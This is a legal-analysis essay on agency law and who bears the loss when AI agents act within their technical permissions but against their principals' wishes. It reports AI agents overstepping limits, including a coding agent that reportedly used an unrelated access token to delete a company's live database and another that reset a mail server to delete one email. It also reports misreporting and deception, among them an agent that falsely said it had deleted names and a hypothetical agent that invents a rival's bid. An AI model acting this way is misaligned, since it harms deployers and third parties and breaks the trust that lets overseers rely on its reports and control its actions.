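# Agency law and liability when AI agents act within their permissions but against their principals' intent

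## Permission, authority and intent: the problem and the law it calls on

Agency law determines when one person's act legally counts as another's. It is part of the common law, which judges build up case by case, and it grew up around brokers, employees and other people who do business for someone else. Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, software that uses an AI model to plan a task and carry it out through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. An AI agent can place an order, sign a contract or delete a file without a person approving that step. The legal question is who bears the loss when an AI agent takes a step that it had the means to take and that no instruction forbade, but that the person who deployed it never wanted.

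In early 2025, a Washington Post journalist gave OpenAI's shopping agent some errands, and it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) classify this as an "errant tool problem", their name for an AI agent that exceeds its user's wishes. The damage can be much worse. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. By his account, a coding agent hit a credential problem while working in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

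### What the software can do, may do and should do

An AI agent's permissions are what it is technically able to do, given its credentials, tools and limits. They are mostly settings that an administrator can look up. Authority is the legal power to bind the person the agent acts for, and it depends on what people communicated to one another and what they could reasonably believe as a result. Intent is what that person wanted done, including what went unsaid.

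Suppose an office manager gives an AI agent the job of keeping the office in printer paper. These are the combinations that matter:

| Permitted | Within authority | Wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It orders ten boxes from the usual supplier. |
| Yes | No | Yes | It buys a discounted printer, which was never its job, and the manager is delighted. |
| **Yes** | **Open to dispute** | **No** | **The case at issue: it orders a three-year supply because the price per box is lowest.** |
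| No | Yes | Yes | The manager approves a large order, and the spending cap blocks it. |
| No | Yes or no | No | It tries to order from a blocked supplier, and the order fails. |

In the marked row, the order went through but the manager would have refused it, so much depends on the middle column, which shows whether the agent had authority. The permissions don't settle that. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel's point that a person who holds power on another's behalf may properly use it for only some of the purposes it could serve. Authority can also extend beyond a principal's private limits if a seller had good reason to believe the agent had it and no way of knowing about those limits.

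An AI agent's permissions are still evidence of its authority. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests that a court might approach the question of authority by asking what credentials, instructions and system access a company gave its agent. Better records help more with these questions than with the rest of the inquiry. For instance, Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show what information each participant saw if a purchase is disputed. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this doesn't help when the agent buys something its user did not approve.

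### Principal, agent and third party

American discussions of agency usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), or the Restatement. The institute's Restatements are scholarly statements of the common law, set out as rules with comments and illustrations. They do not bind courts. Courts usually give them more weight than other secondary sources, according to Gonzaga University School of Law's library guide, *Restatements*. The American Law Institute (2025) describes their content as the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it, which gives the drafters some room to go beyond existing law.

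The Restatement of Agency can represent the law of all fifty states with less distortion than one might expect. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott credits the three Restatements (1933, 1958 and 2006) with making the states' agency law more uniform, though this is an insider's view, since DeMott was the chief drafter of the 2006 version. Seven states have codified many of the general doctrines, and even there the results often match the common law. Baker McKenzie finds few American statutes or judgments that explicitly mention AI agents, so courts must work mostly from the older doctrines.

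Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty and must put the principal's interests first. A third party is anyone else who deals with the agent or is harmed by what the agent does. Lawyers disagree about whether software can ever be an agent in this sense. Calling software an "AI agent" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because computer scientists use "agent" for almost anything that acts, while a legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another as the Restatement describes.

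When a legal agent with authority signs a contract and names the principal, the contract is between the principal and the third party, and the principal owes the price. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute for the principal.

Dalley (2011), in *A Theory of Agency Law*, compares agency to a technology because a person who uses agents gets more done than one person could. Without agency law, the consequences of an agent's acts would fall on the agent or on whoever the acts affected. The law assigns the reasonably foreseeable consequences to the principal because the principal chose to work through someone else. The principal keeps the profits for the same reason. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the opposite rule. If principals could keep their agents' good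 bargains and disown the bad ones, third parties could never rely on an agent, and principals would lose the ability to do business at scale.

Dalley anticipates the objection that appointing an agent is only a remote cause of what the agent later does, and that other causes are usually closer to the harm. She answers that the appointment is more than an ordinary background condition because it puts an agent out in the world where the principal would otherwise have acted in person. That seems right for a sales clerk. But the nearest cause of an AI agent's unwanted act may be a model output that nobody at the deploying firm could have predicted in detail. Much then depends on how broadly a court describes what had to be foreseeable. It is easy to foresee that an agent might buy too much, but the particular way it does so may not be foreseeable.

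The economist Eric Rasmusen (2004) asks whether a contract should bind a principal who would disavow it immediately. His test, which he compares to reasoning in accident law, is which party could have avoided the unwanted deal at the lowest cost. Often that is the principal, who picks the agent and writes the instructions. It could also be a supplier who had good reason to find the order odd and could have checked it with one phone call.

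*The Essential Roles of Agency Law* (Rauterberg, 2020) puts less weight on explaining delegation. It argues that standard-form contracts could do much of what agency law does in commerce, and that agency law matters just as much for its effect on which creditors can reach which assets. That may well be true among firms that deal with each other willingly, but it is less persuasive for someone who never dealt with the principal, since that person has no contract to rely on.

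### Owing a contract and paying for a wrong

When an agent makes a contract, the issue is whether the principal must perform it, for example by taking the goods or paying the price, or pay damages for refusing. The principal can be bound even if nobody behaved badly. The outcome depends on the agent's authority and on what the third party knew and could reasonably believe.

A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud or negligence, for which a court can order compensation. The victim may be a stranger who never relied on the agent's authority, such as a pedestrian run over by a delivery driver. Authority in the contract sense is therefore often irrelevant, and courts look at how the harmful act related to the agent's job.

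A principal can be liable for a tort in two ways. One is vicarious liability, which is liability for somebody else's wrong. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment, roughly while doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency and business organisations, calls this liability automatic, because the employer has to pay even if it hired well, trained well and supervised closely. This rule counts an agent as an employee only if the principal is entitled to control how the agent does the work, even if it never uses that power.

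Direct liability is liability for one's own fault. DeMott gives the example of a brokerage employee who defrauds investors who are not the firm's clients, in transactions that don't go through the firm. The employee has no authority of any kind to bind the firm, but the firm can still be liable if it was negligent in hiring or supervising the employee, for example because the employee's history made the fraud foreseeable. For an AI agent, the equivalent fault would be carelessness in choosing, configuring or supervising it.

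The distinction matters more for software than for people. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee committed, so it requires both an employee and a wrong by that employee. Direct liability requires neither, so a claimant who cannot persuade a court that a program can commit a tort can still argue that the people who set it up are liable.

### Whose intent, and how much of it reaches the software

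An AI agent usually involves several companies. The developer builds the model or the product, the deployer puts it into use, and the user gives it a task. The deployer and the user may be the same, as when a firm buys a product and runs it for its own needs.

The parties behind an AI agent can want different things. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company running the service has a deal with that seller. The purchase satisfies the instruction, and the user may never learn about the lower price. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that current agency law lacks adequate tools for such background parties, and proposes reworking those tools rather than abandoning them. So it matters who did not want an "unwanted" act, since the deployer may be appalled by something that follows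 naturally from a choice the developer made.

Even with a single principal whose wishes are clear, instructions in ordinary language leave most things out. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform the AI agent should use, what kinds of transaction it may enter, which customers it may pursue, and how it may market to them. The AI agent has to settle all of these somehow to carry out the instruction.

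The Restatement's drafters recognized this problem in human agents, and a comment that Kolt quotes explains that control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Older software came fairly close to being such an automaton. Desai and Riedl illustrate the difference with a chess program. If the program can perceive only the board and make only legal moves, "win" is a complete instruction. If it can act beyond the board, it could also win by distracting the opponent or by making illegal moves while the opponent looks away. An AI agent built on a language model is like the program that can act beyond the board, since there is no discrete limit on what it might generate.

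Longer instructions help up to a point. But principals also leave gaps on purpose, because the agent knows the work better or because nobody can list every contingency in advance. A manager who has to spell out and approve each step has not delegated much. With a human agent, the duty of loyalty and the fear of a lawsuit or a lost job cover part of what the instructions omit. Desai and Riedl observe that software is not aware of penalties in this way. Training can make a model better at inferring what a user meant, and Riedl and Desai think it makes overtly harmful plans increasingly unlikely when the user means no harm. But they expect ordinary overstepping to continue. In their egg example, "get the best price" is a sensible inference from a grocery order until bird flu pushes prices up, and then the software has to weigh a high price against not buying a staple.

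### A purchasing agent and three acts

A wholesaler uses an AI agent, developed by another company, to buy its stock. The wholesaler is both deployer and user. The agent has a mailbox, logins to suppliers' portals and a limit of $50,000 per order. The wholesaler tells it to keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost, but gives it no instructions about contract length, bargaining tactics or the treatment of other buyers. The agent then does the following.

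- Act A: It signs a non-cancellable one-year contract with a supplier for $48,000.
- Act B: While negotiating with a different supplier, it writes that a rival has bid 20% less. No rival has made such a bid, and the supplier loses $9,000 as a result.
- Act C: On a portal that several buyers share, it cancels another buyer's reservation, which the portal lets it do. The cancellation costs that buyer $30,000.

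Nobody at the wholesaler asked for any of these acts or knew of them beforehand, and the purchasing manager would have stopped each one. The supplier in Act A now wants its contract performed, the supplier in Act B wants $9,000, and the buyer in Act C, who has never dealt with the wholesaler, wants $30,000.

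## Whether an AI agent can be an agent in law

If a human buyer had signed the one-year contract in Act A, the supplier would start by arguing under agency law that the buyer was the wholesaler's agent, so the contract may bind the wholesaler. The supplier can make the same argument about software only if software can be an agent in law. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that software can't be an agent under the common law, but also cites a good deal of scholarship that disagrees.

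### The definition, element by element

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency by four elements: two persons, assent by both, control by the principal, and fiduciary duties for the agent. If any of these is missing, the relationship isn't agency, and the rules on authority don't apply to it directly.

For this purpose, a person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe obligations. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* includes individuals, corporations, other associations that the law recognizes, and governments. The standard for human agents is low enough that a minor can bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the minor personally. An AI agent that negotiates better than most people still does not qualify, because skill does not make it a person. Even some special legal status may not be enough. Maritime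 law can hold a ship itself liable, but DeMott points out that a ship is not a principal because it neither appoints nor controls "its" lawyer.

Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" at common law, and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kleinberger teaches the same rule, even for a program that serves as an intermediary between two parties. Kolt finds two weaknesses in the comment. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes, and the comment cites only one article in support while omitting earlier work that supported a different view. In 1997, for instance, John Fischer argued that the law should treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it like one.

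The comment dates from 2006, long before language models could be given a budget and an email account, but the objection about personhood doesn't depend on what software can do. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, notes that legislatures confer legal capacity and computing power does not. A legislature could grant it to AI agents, though this might not help anyone who suffers a loss. In a 2026 paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to modern companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Personhood alone would let a claimant name an AI agent as a defendant, but it would not give the agent assets or a representative.

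Assent is easier to find on the principal's side than on the agent's. A wholesaler that gives an AI agent logins and tells it to buy stock has plainly shown that it wants the software to act for it. As for the agent, a model can produce words of agreement, and courts usually judge assent by outward signs. *The Phantom Agent* argues that legal intent was never a simple report on inner mental states and that courts routinely infer or impute it. On that reasoning, a court might find assent in the way the software behaves. However, a human who agrees to be an agent also takes on duties and becomes answerable for breaking them. The same words from a program create no such obligation, so inferring intent from its behavior is not enough to make it an agent in law.

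Control is the element of agency that software comes closest to satisfying. DeMott discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a commercial sponsor gave a website's operator $8,000 but had no right to control what the operator published. The judges all agreed that the operator was not the sponsor's agent. The deployer of an AI agent has much more control than that sponsor did, because it can rewrite the instructions, withdraw the logins or switch the software off. Cheong, Hua and colleagues object in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that control is spread across the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions, the tools and the safety filters, much of which a user can neither see nor change. They are right, but agency law has never required complete control. Shared control seems to matter more for deciding which company should pay than for deciding whether there is an agent at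 all.

Cheong and colleagues examine the fiduciary duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and conclude that AI agents can't fulfill any of them. They cite tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted some names when they were still in its session's context, and another that reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

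These failures are real, but they don't fully support the paper's conclusion. A broker who takes kickbacks has breached a duty but is still an agent. The argument may also weaken each year as better models make fewer such mistakes. Better models would not change the paper's point about enforcement, which is that a principal can't recover anything from an AI agent because it has no money of its own. It is hard to see what it would mean for such a thing to *owe* a duty, rather than just behave as if it did.

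*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier anonymous version of the same argument, also considers whether an AI agent could be a subagent, an agent appointed by another agent to help with the principal's work. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches new authors' books to publishers. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The software can't pay damages, and LitAI's instructions override the author's. So the plausible legal agent is LitAI, the company. Agency law then applies normally between the author and LitAI, which uses the software to do its job.

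### The instrument view

DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, returned to the subject in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. According to Mik's review, DeMott classes agentic AI as an instrument that a developer builds and a user puts to work, and not as the legal agent of either, even though it can work without supervision. DeMott bases this conclusion on the elements of section 1.01 and on the rule that an agent is liable for losses it causes, which requires the agent to have assets of its own.

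Around 2006, DeMott compared the "electronic agents" of that time to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. The comparison now fits less well as a description of what the software does, since an AI agent can choose a supplier or make up a rival's bid. It holds up better as a claim about legal status, because someone who loses money through an AI agent or a fax machine must still find a human being or company to sue.

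The 2026 article also warns against borrowing from agency law selectively. A court might adopt the useful rules on authority but not those on consent, loyalty and the agent's own liability. DeMott thinks this could separate the legal terms from the detailed rules that give them meaning. Borrowing the whole body of law would also cause problems, such as treating a deployer as knowing whatever its AI agent "knows". DeMott accepts that the rules on appearances could still protect third parties, but Mik doubts that people who deal with a company's software perceive a separate agent at all.

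Bayern (2025) argues in *False agency in artificial intelligence* that it is not useful to think of language models or chatbots as agents, and that they pose little challenge to the common law's traditional concepts. In earlier work that Kolt quotes, Bayern complained that agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms". In Act A, for example, a court could ask what the wholesaler set up and what the supplier reasonably took the signed contract to mean, without also having to work out what authority a program had.

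### Arguments for extending agency law to software

The argument for treating AI agents as legal agents starts from what they do. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, observes that agents are already expected under agency law to have intelligence and discretion, and to depart at times from what the principal expected or even instructed. This fits all three of the wholesaler's problems much better than the law on tools such as typewriters does. Scherer's argument shows that agency law is relevant to AI agents, but not that an AI agent is a person, as section 1.01 requires an agent to be. Its supporters therefore need some way around that section.

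The law could treat software as a "constructive" agent, meaning that it would treat software as if it had the status of an agent even though it doesn't. Chopra and White, whose book argues that artificial agents could have legal personhood, also suggest this more modest category. Scholz (2017) develops it for contracts in *Algorithmic Contracts*. When an algorithm plays a role like a human agent's in forming a contract, Scholz would treat the company using it as having authorized or ratified the result.

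The premise concerns why firms use such algorithms. Trading firms, for example, run programs to find advantageous deals that none of their analysts, or even the programmers, could have thought of. A firm that uses a program this way has a weak complaint if it says it never had a particular deal in mind. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) limits the argument to transactions between businesses, which would cover Act A. The argument has little bearing on Acts B and C, where the claimants want compensation for a wrong, not performance of a contract. Even in Act A, the instrument view reaches the same result in fewer steps. Constructive agency would add only the question of whether the contract was within the software's authority, and the wholesaler is the party that would want to raise it.

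Kolt suggests that the two camps might agree if they treated agency as a matter of degree, with the case for applying agency law growing with the software's autonomy. But a court must either allow or refuse a deployer's defense that its AI agent exceeded its authority, so somebody would have to set a threshold. The policy writer Dean Ball explains why this is difficult in Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* (2024). A trading firm's system could make millions of dollars in a day, while GPT-4 could write poems about thermodynamics, and it was not obvious which was more capable in a sense that should matter to the law. Opacity isn't a good threshold either, since drivers remain responsible for how they use cruise control even though few of them could explain how it works.

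Kolt's use of agency law is more cautious than a theory of degrees. Kolt treats agency law as an "analytic lens" for problems such as hidden information and divided loyalty, and leaves aside whether the doctrine applies directly to AI agents. DeMott's warning is a weaker objection to this approach, because one can learn from the history of dishonest brokers without claiming that a program has authority to sign contracts.

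Ball would rather have courts adapt agency law one dispute at a time than have anyone design a complete system in advance. Under his proposal, AI models are tools and their users answer for what they do, unless a model "wildly" violates the scope of its employment. The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's prompt would together define that scope. He imagines a user who asks an AI agent for a plane ticket. If the agent books a poor flight, civil courts can resolve the dispute as they routinely resolve similar ambiguities. If it kidnaps an airline executive's son to get the ticket, it has acted far outside its scope. The proposal is sensible about extreme cases, but most unwanted acts will look more like Act A. Ball says that either the user or the developer might be liable in the cases in between, depending on the facts, and that courts can work this out. He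 may be right, but this gives deployers little help in predicting when they would be liable.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for inaccurate summaries by its human writers and is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If using AI instead removed that liability, they say, companies would have a reason to replace people with less reliable software. They cite Air Canada, which argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and lost. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that full liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, and consider that acceptable.

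Legal-agent status is an odd way to pursue Schneier and Sanders's aim, because a company is not liable for everything its human agents do. If an AI agent were a full legal agent, its deployer could use the same defenses that a principal has against liability for a human agent's acts. The instrument view serves their aim better, at least for contracts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, decided a case about who acts when a person uses an AI agent on someone else's website. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to address AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute.

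Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant, that can find and buy products on Amazon through the user's own password-protected account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant an identifying label that would have let Amazon detect and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute.

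In March 2026, the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the case is decided. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the account holders' authorization was not enough. Perplexity appealed, and Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that temporary stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect.

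The appeal depended on how the product works. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs the user's direction as well as the servers' instructions.

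Circuit Judges Milan D. Smith Jr. and Eric C. Tung and District Judge John Charles Hinderaker (SCC Online, 2026) vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, so they did not need to decide whether Perplexity had permission.

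The panel distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the court held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. That court had focused on authorization and only assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. The panel found *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) more comparable. That case involved a browser extension that collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but in both cases the defendant's servers had no direct contact with the website's.

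The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI-assisted browser. Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason as its federal one. The California statute is broader, but it still focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

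The court kept its ruling narrow. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. A footnote adds that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control how its customers access the site. ZwillGen points out that the court didn't rule out that a developer could control an AI agent closely enough to be the one who accesses a website. Ropes & Gray thinks the result might change if an AI agent contacted a website directly from the developer's servers. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look harder at what software providers do to help their users. He says a provider that does too much would become the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows how much is too much.

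The Ninth Circuit was interpreting two words in a computer-crime statute, "whoever" and "accesses". It did not decide whether the Assistant was anybody's agent at common law, and it ruled at a preliminary stage, when the question was whether Amazon would probably win. Comet's users wanted the Assistant to shop on Amazon, and Amazon objected. Lawyers will no doubt quote "a tool, not a person" in disputes about acts the user did not want, because the phrase is so close to the Restatement's comment on computer programs. It gives the instrument view some support by analogy, but the court did not have to consider who should bear the loss when the user objects too.

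### How legal status changes a deployer's defenses

Suppose first that the wholesaler's AI agent were a legal agent. In Act A, the wholesaler could argue that a non-cancellable one-year contract went beyond the agent's authority. The supplier would have to show that the agent had authority, or that the wholesaler had made it reasonable to think so. In Acts B and C, the wholesaler could argue that the agent had stopped doing its job, as employers sometimes do when an employee injures someone on a private errand.

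Simon Chesterman sees these defenses as a reason not to apply agency law to AI. A principal generally isn't liable for acts outside an agent's actual or apparent authority, so the doctrine "ceases to be useful" where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Chesterman adds that the doctrine presumes that the AI system itself bears some responsibility. A third party who can't recover from the principal of a human agent can often sue the agent, who may have savings or insurance. If a deployer succeeds with the same defense for an AI agent, the third party can't recover from the software and is left with, at most, a claim against its developer.

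If the AI agent is a tool, its user cannot rely on agency law's defenses. DeMott drew this conclusion in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. The user of a malfunctioning program is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument, even if nobody anticipated the fault, and the program is not like an employee on a "frolic". The wholesaler could not say in Act A that its software lacked authority to sign, because on this view the wholesaler itself signed, using software. It might have other arguments, such as mistake, but they would concern its own contract.

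Tort claims are less straightforward, because treating an act as the wholesaler's own does not make it wrongful. Fraud usually requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true, and nobody at the wholesaler knew about the invented bid in Act B. The buyer in Act C might have to show that the wholesaler was careless in how it set up or supervised the software. If a human employee had wrongfully cancelled the reservation while doing assigned work, the wholesaler would have been vicariously liable. That rule does not apply if the AI agent is a tool, because there is no employee. The wholesaler might therefore want its AI agent to be treated as a legal agent when the supplier in Act A sues, but as a tool when the buyer in Act C sues.

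## Actual authority: what the principal's instructions allow

If a court applied agency law to the wholesaler's software, directly or by analogy, the wholesaler's first defense in Act A would probably be that it never authorized a non-cancellable one-year contract. That defense concerns actual authority, which a principal gives through its words or conduct toward the agent. The supplier's beliefs don't affect actual authority, although appearances can sometimes bind a principal to a contract it never authorized.

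### What an agent may reasonably believe

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations to the agent", meaning what the principal has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), a set of notes for law students, treats the belief's reasonableness and its link to the principal's conduct as separate points to check.

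A principal can therefore authorize an act that it does not want. If the wholesaler's purchasing manager dislikes long contracts but has never shown it, the dislike does not limit a buyer's authority. Later regret doesn't limit it either. Desai and Riedl cite Restatement illustrations in which a principal gives an agent wide discretion and may later wish it hadn't, but the agent's acts still bind the principal if they were reasonable.

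Authority is express when the principal directs the act, and implied when the act is a means of carrying out what the principal directed. Section 2.02 extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country and may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf even though nobody mentioned it. An agent who agrees to repair someone's brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a particular socket, but has no authority to open a laboratory and develop a new kind of brake.

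Real disputes fall between these extremes. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), which Desai and Riedl cite, authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant, who would need somewhere to live, included authority to deal with their housing and transport. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), an attorney who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The agreement gave up the client's right to a trial and did nothing for the estate plan, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it.

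### Interpreting instructions, and when to ask

Under section 2.02, if an agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning is decisive. Otherwise the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the facts it has notice of and its duty of loyalty. Kolt quotes a comment that requires the agent to infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". Even when an instruction is clear and detailed, the agent must still decide what to do when it acts.

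The duty of loyalty rules out some interpretations that the words of the principal's instructions alone would allow. DeMott, whom Kolt quotes, writes that an agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. In Riedl and Desai's example, an AI agent bought from its operator's partner although another seller was cheaper. The price was within the user's limit, but a human shopper who did the same would probably have lacked actual authority, since a loyal shopper would not treat a price ceiling as permission to pass over the better offer.

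Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even without a new instruction, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. In Riedl and Desai's grocery example, a standing order for eggs might authorize purchases at ordinary prices but not at triple the price after an outbreak of bird flu. A human shopper would notice the change and perhaps call home.

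Agents sometimes have a duty to ask their principals for clarification. Kolt draws this duty from DeMott and from the leading English treatise, *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, but adds that asking burdens the principal. The case for asking seems strongest when an act is expensive and hard to reverse and the principal is easy to reach. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be "humble", meaning uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. But many deployers choose AI agents to avoid answering questions. A deployer that switches off approval requests has weaker grounds to complain that its agent didn't ask.

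Desai and Riedl's courier example shows how these rules work when asking is impractical. At 3 p.m., you tell your assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and you pick up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 and the postal service at $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority, because the document was urgent, you didn't say how to send it, and people commonly use FedEx.

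That seems right, though small changes to the facts could reverse the answer. If you had complained the week before about the cost of couriers, the assistant would have reason to doubt that you wanted one, even if a stranger would not. Chartering a plane would also get the document there on time, but no reasonable assistant would think you wanted that. Desai and Riedl cite an example from Yonadav Shavit and colleagues in which an AI agent has to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The ticket serves the objective, so under a test based only on whether an act helped with the task, far too many acts would be authorized.

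The limits of authority also determine whether the principal or the agent pays. If the assistant acted within their authority and paid FedEx with their own money, you would have to reimburse the $150 and cover any legal costs that arose from the authorized work. But section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions, and *Agents Aren't Agents* lists liability to the principal as the consequence of breaching an agent's duties. An assistant who chartered the plane might therefore have to bear the cost. Costs can't be divided this way between a deployer and an AI agent, because the AI agent spends the deployer's money from the start.

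### Why a key is not an instruction

Suppose a company's owner gives a bookkeeper the key to the safe to put away the day's takings. The key lets the bookkeeper empty the safe, but the bookkeeper could not reasonably believe that the owner wants that. Section 8.05 separately forbids an agent to use the principal's property for the agent's own purposes. The key is still evidence of authority, because an owner who hands it over evidently wants the bookkeeper to open the safe for some purpose.

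An AI agent's permissions are evidence in the same way, but some are much better evidence than others. The wholesaler's limit of $50,000 per order is fairly good evidence, since somebody presumably chose the figure with purchasing in mind. A default setting that nobody looked at is weak evidence of anyone's wishes. Section 3.01 bases actual authority on a manifestation from principal to agent, and an access right is hard to treat as a manifestation if the principal did not know it existed.

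Computer-crime law uses a different test. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money, although department policy allowed searches only for law enforcement purposes. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The justices held, six to three, that he had not violated the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

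The statute covers a person who has permission to use a computer but obtains information from files, folders or databases that are off-limits. The opinion, quoted in IPWatchdog (2021), excludes people with "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them". The sergeant was entitled to retrieve license-plate records, so his reason for retrieving this one didn't matter. The majority worried that the government's interpretation would criminalize a great deal of ordinary computer use.

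Under agency law, the sergeant's reason would have mattered. He could not have believed that his department wanted him to sell a search, so he had no actual authority to do it, even though his login worked. *Van Buren* is therefore little help to a claimant trying to show that an AI agent had authority. A valid login might defeat a hacking charge without settling whether the deployer authorized what the software did with that access.

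Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, tries to bring the two bodies of law closer. Wu would presume that a company whose AI agent carries out a user's task inherits the user's right to access a website. The presumption would fail if the company used the session for its own ends, because delegated authority extends only to the user's objectives and acts necessary or incidental to them. This is a sensible way to deal with a provider that uses customers' logins for its own projects, but it is less useful for unwanted acts such as Act A, in which the software was working on the user's task and no provider had a project of its own.

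### Whose belief counts when the agent is software

Section 2.01 depends on what the agent believed, which is hard to define for software. Kolt notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that researchers are still investigating whether models report such knowledge accurately.

The difficulty is smaller if the legal agent is a company, like the imaginary literary agency LitAI in *Agents Aren't Agents*. Wu similarly argues that the provider behind the code, not the code itself, can hold and exceed delegated authority. When the agent is a company, a court can ask what its staff reasonably believed about the client's instructions, though they may know nothing about the particular act in dispute. The wholesaler has no such intermediary because it runs the software for itself.

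A court applying section 2.01 to the wholesaler's AI agent could examine the system's recorded reasoning, ask what a reasonable human would have believed in its place, or consider only the principal's words and settings. The choice matters most when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts a task) is vague. Suppose the wholesaler's prompt was: "You handle purchasing. Keep us stocked at the lowest cost and use good judgment."

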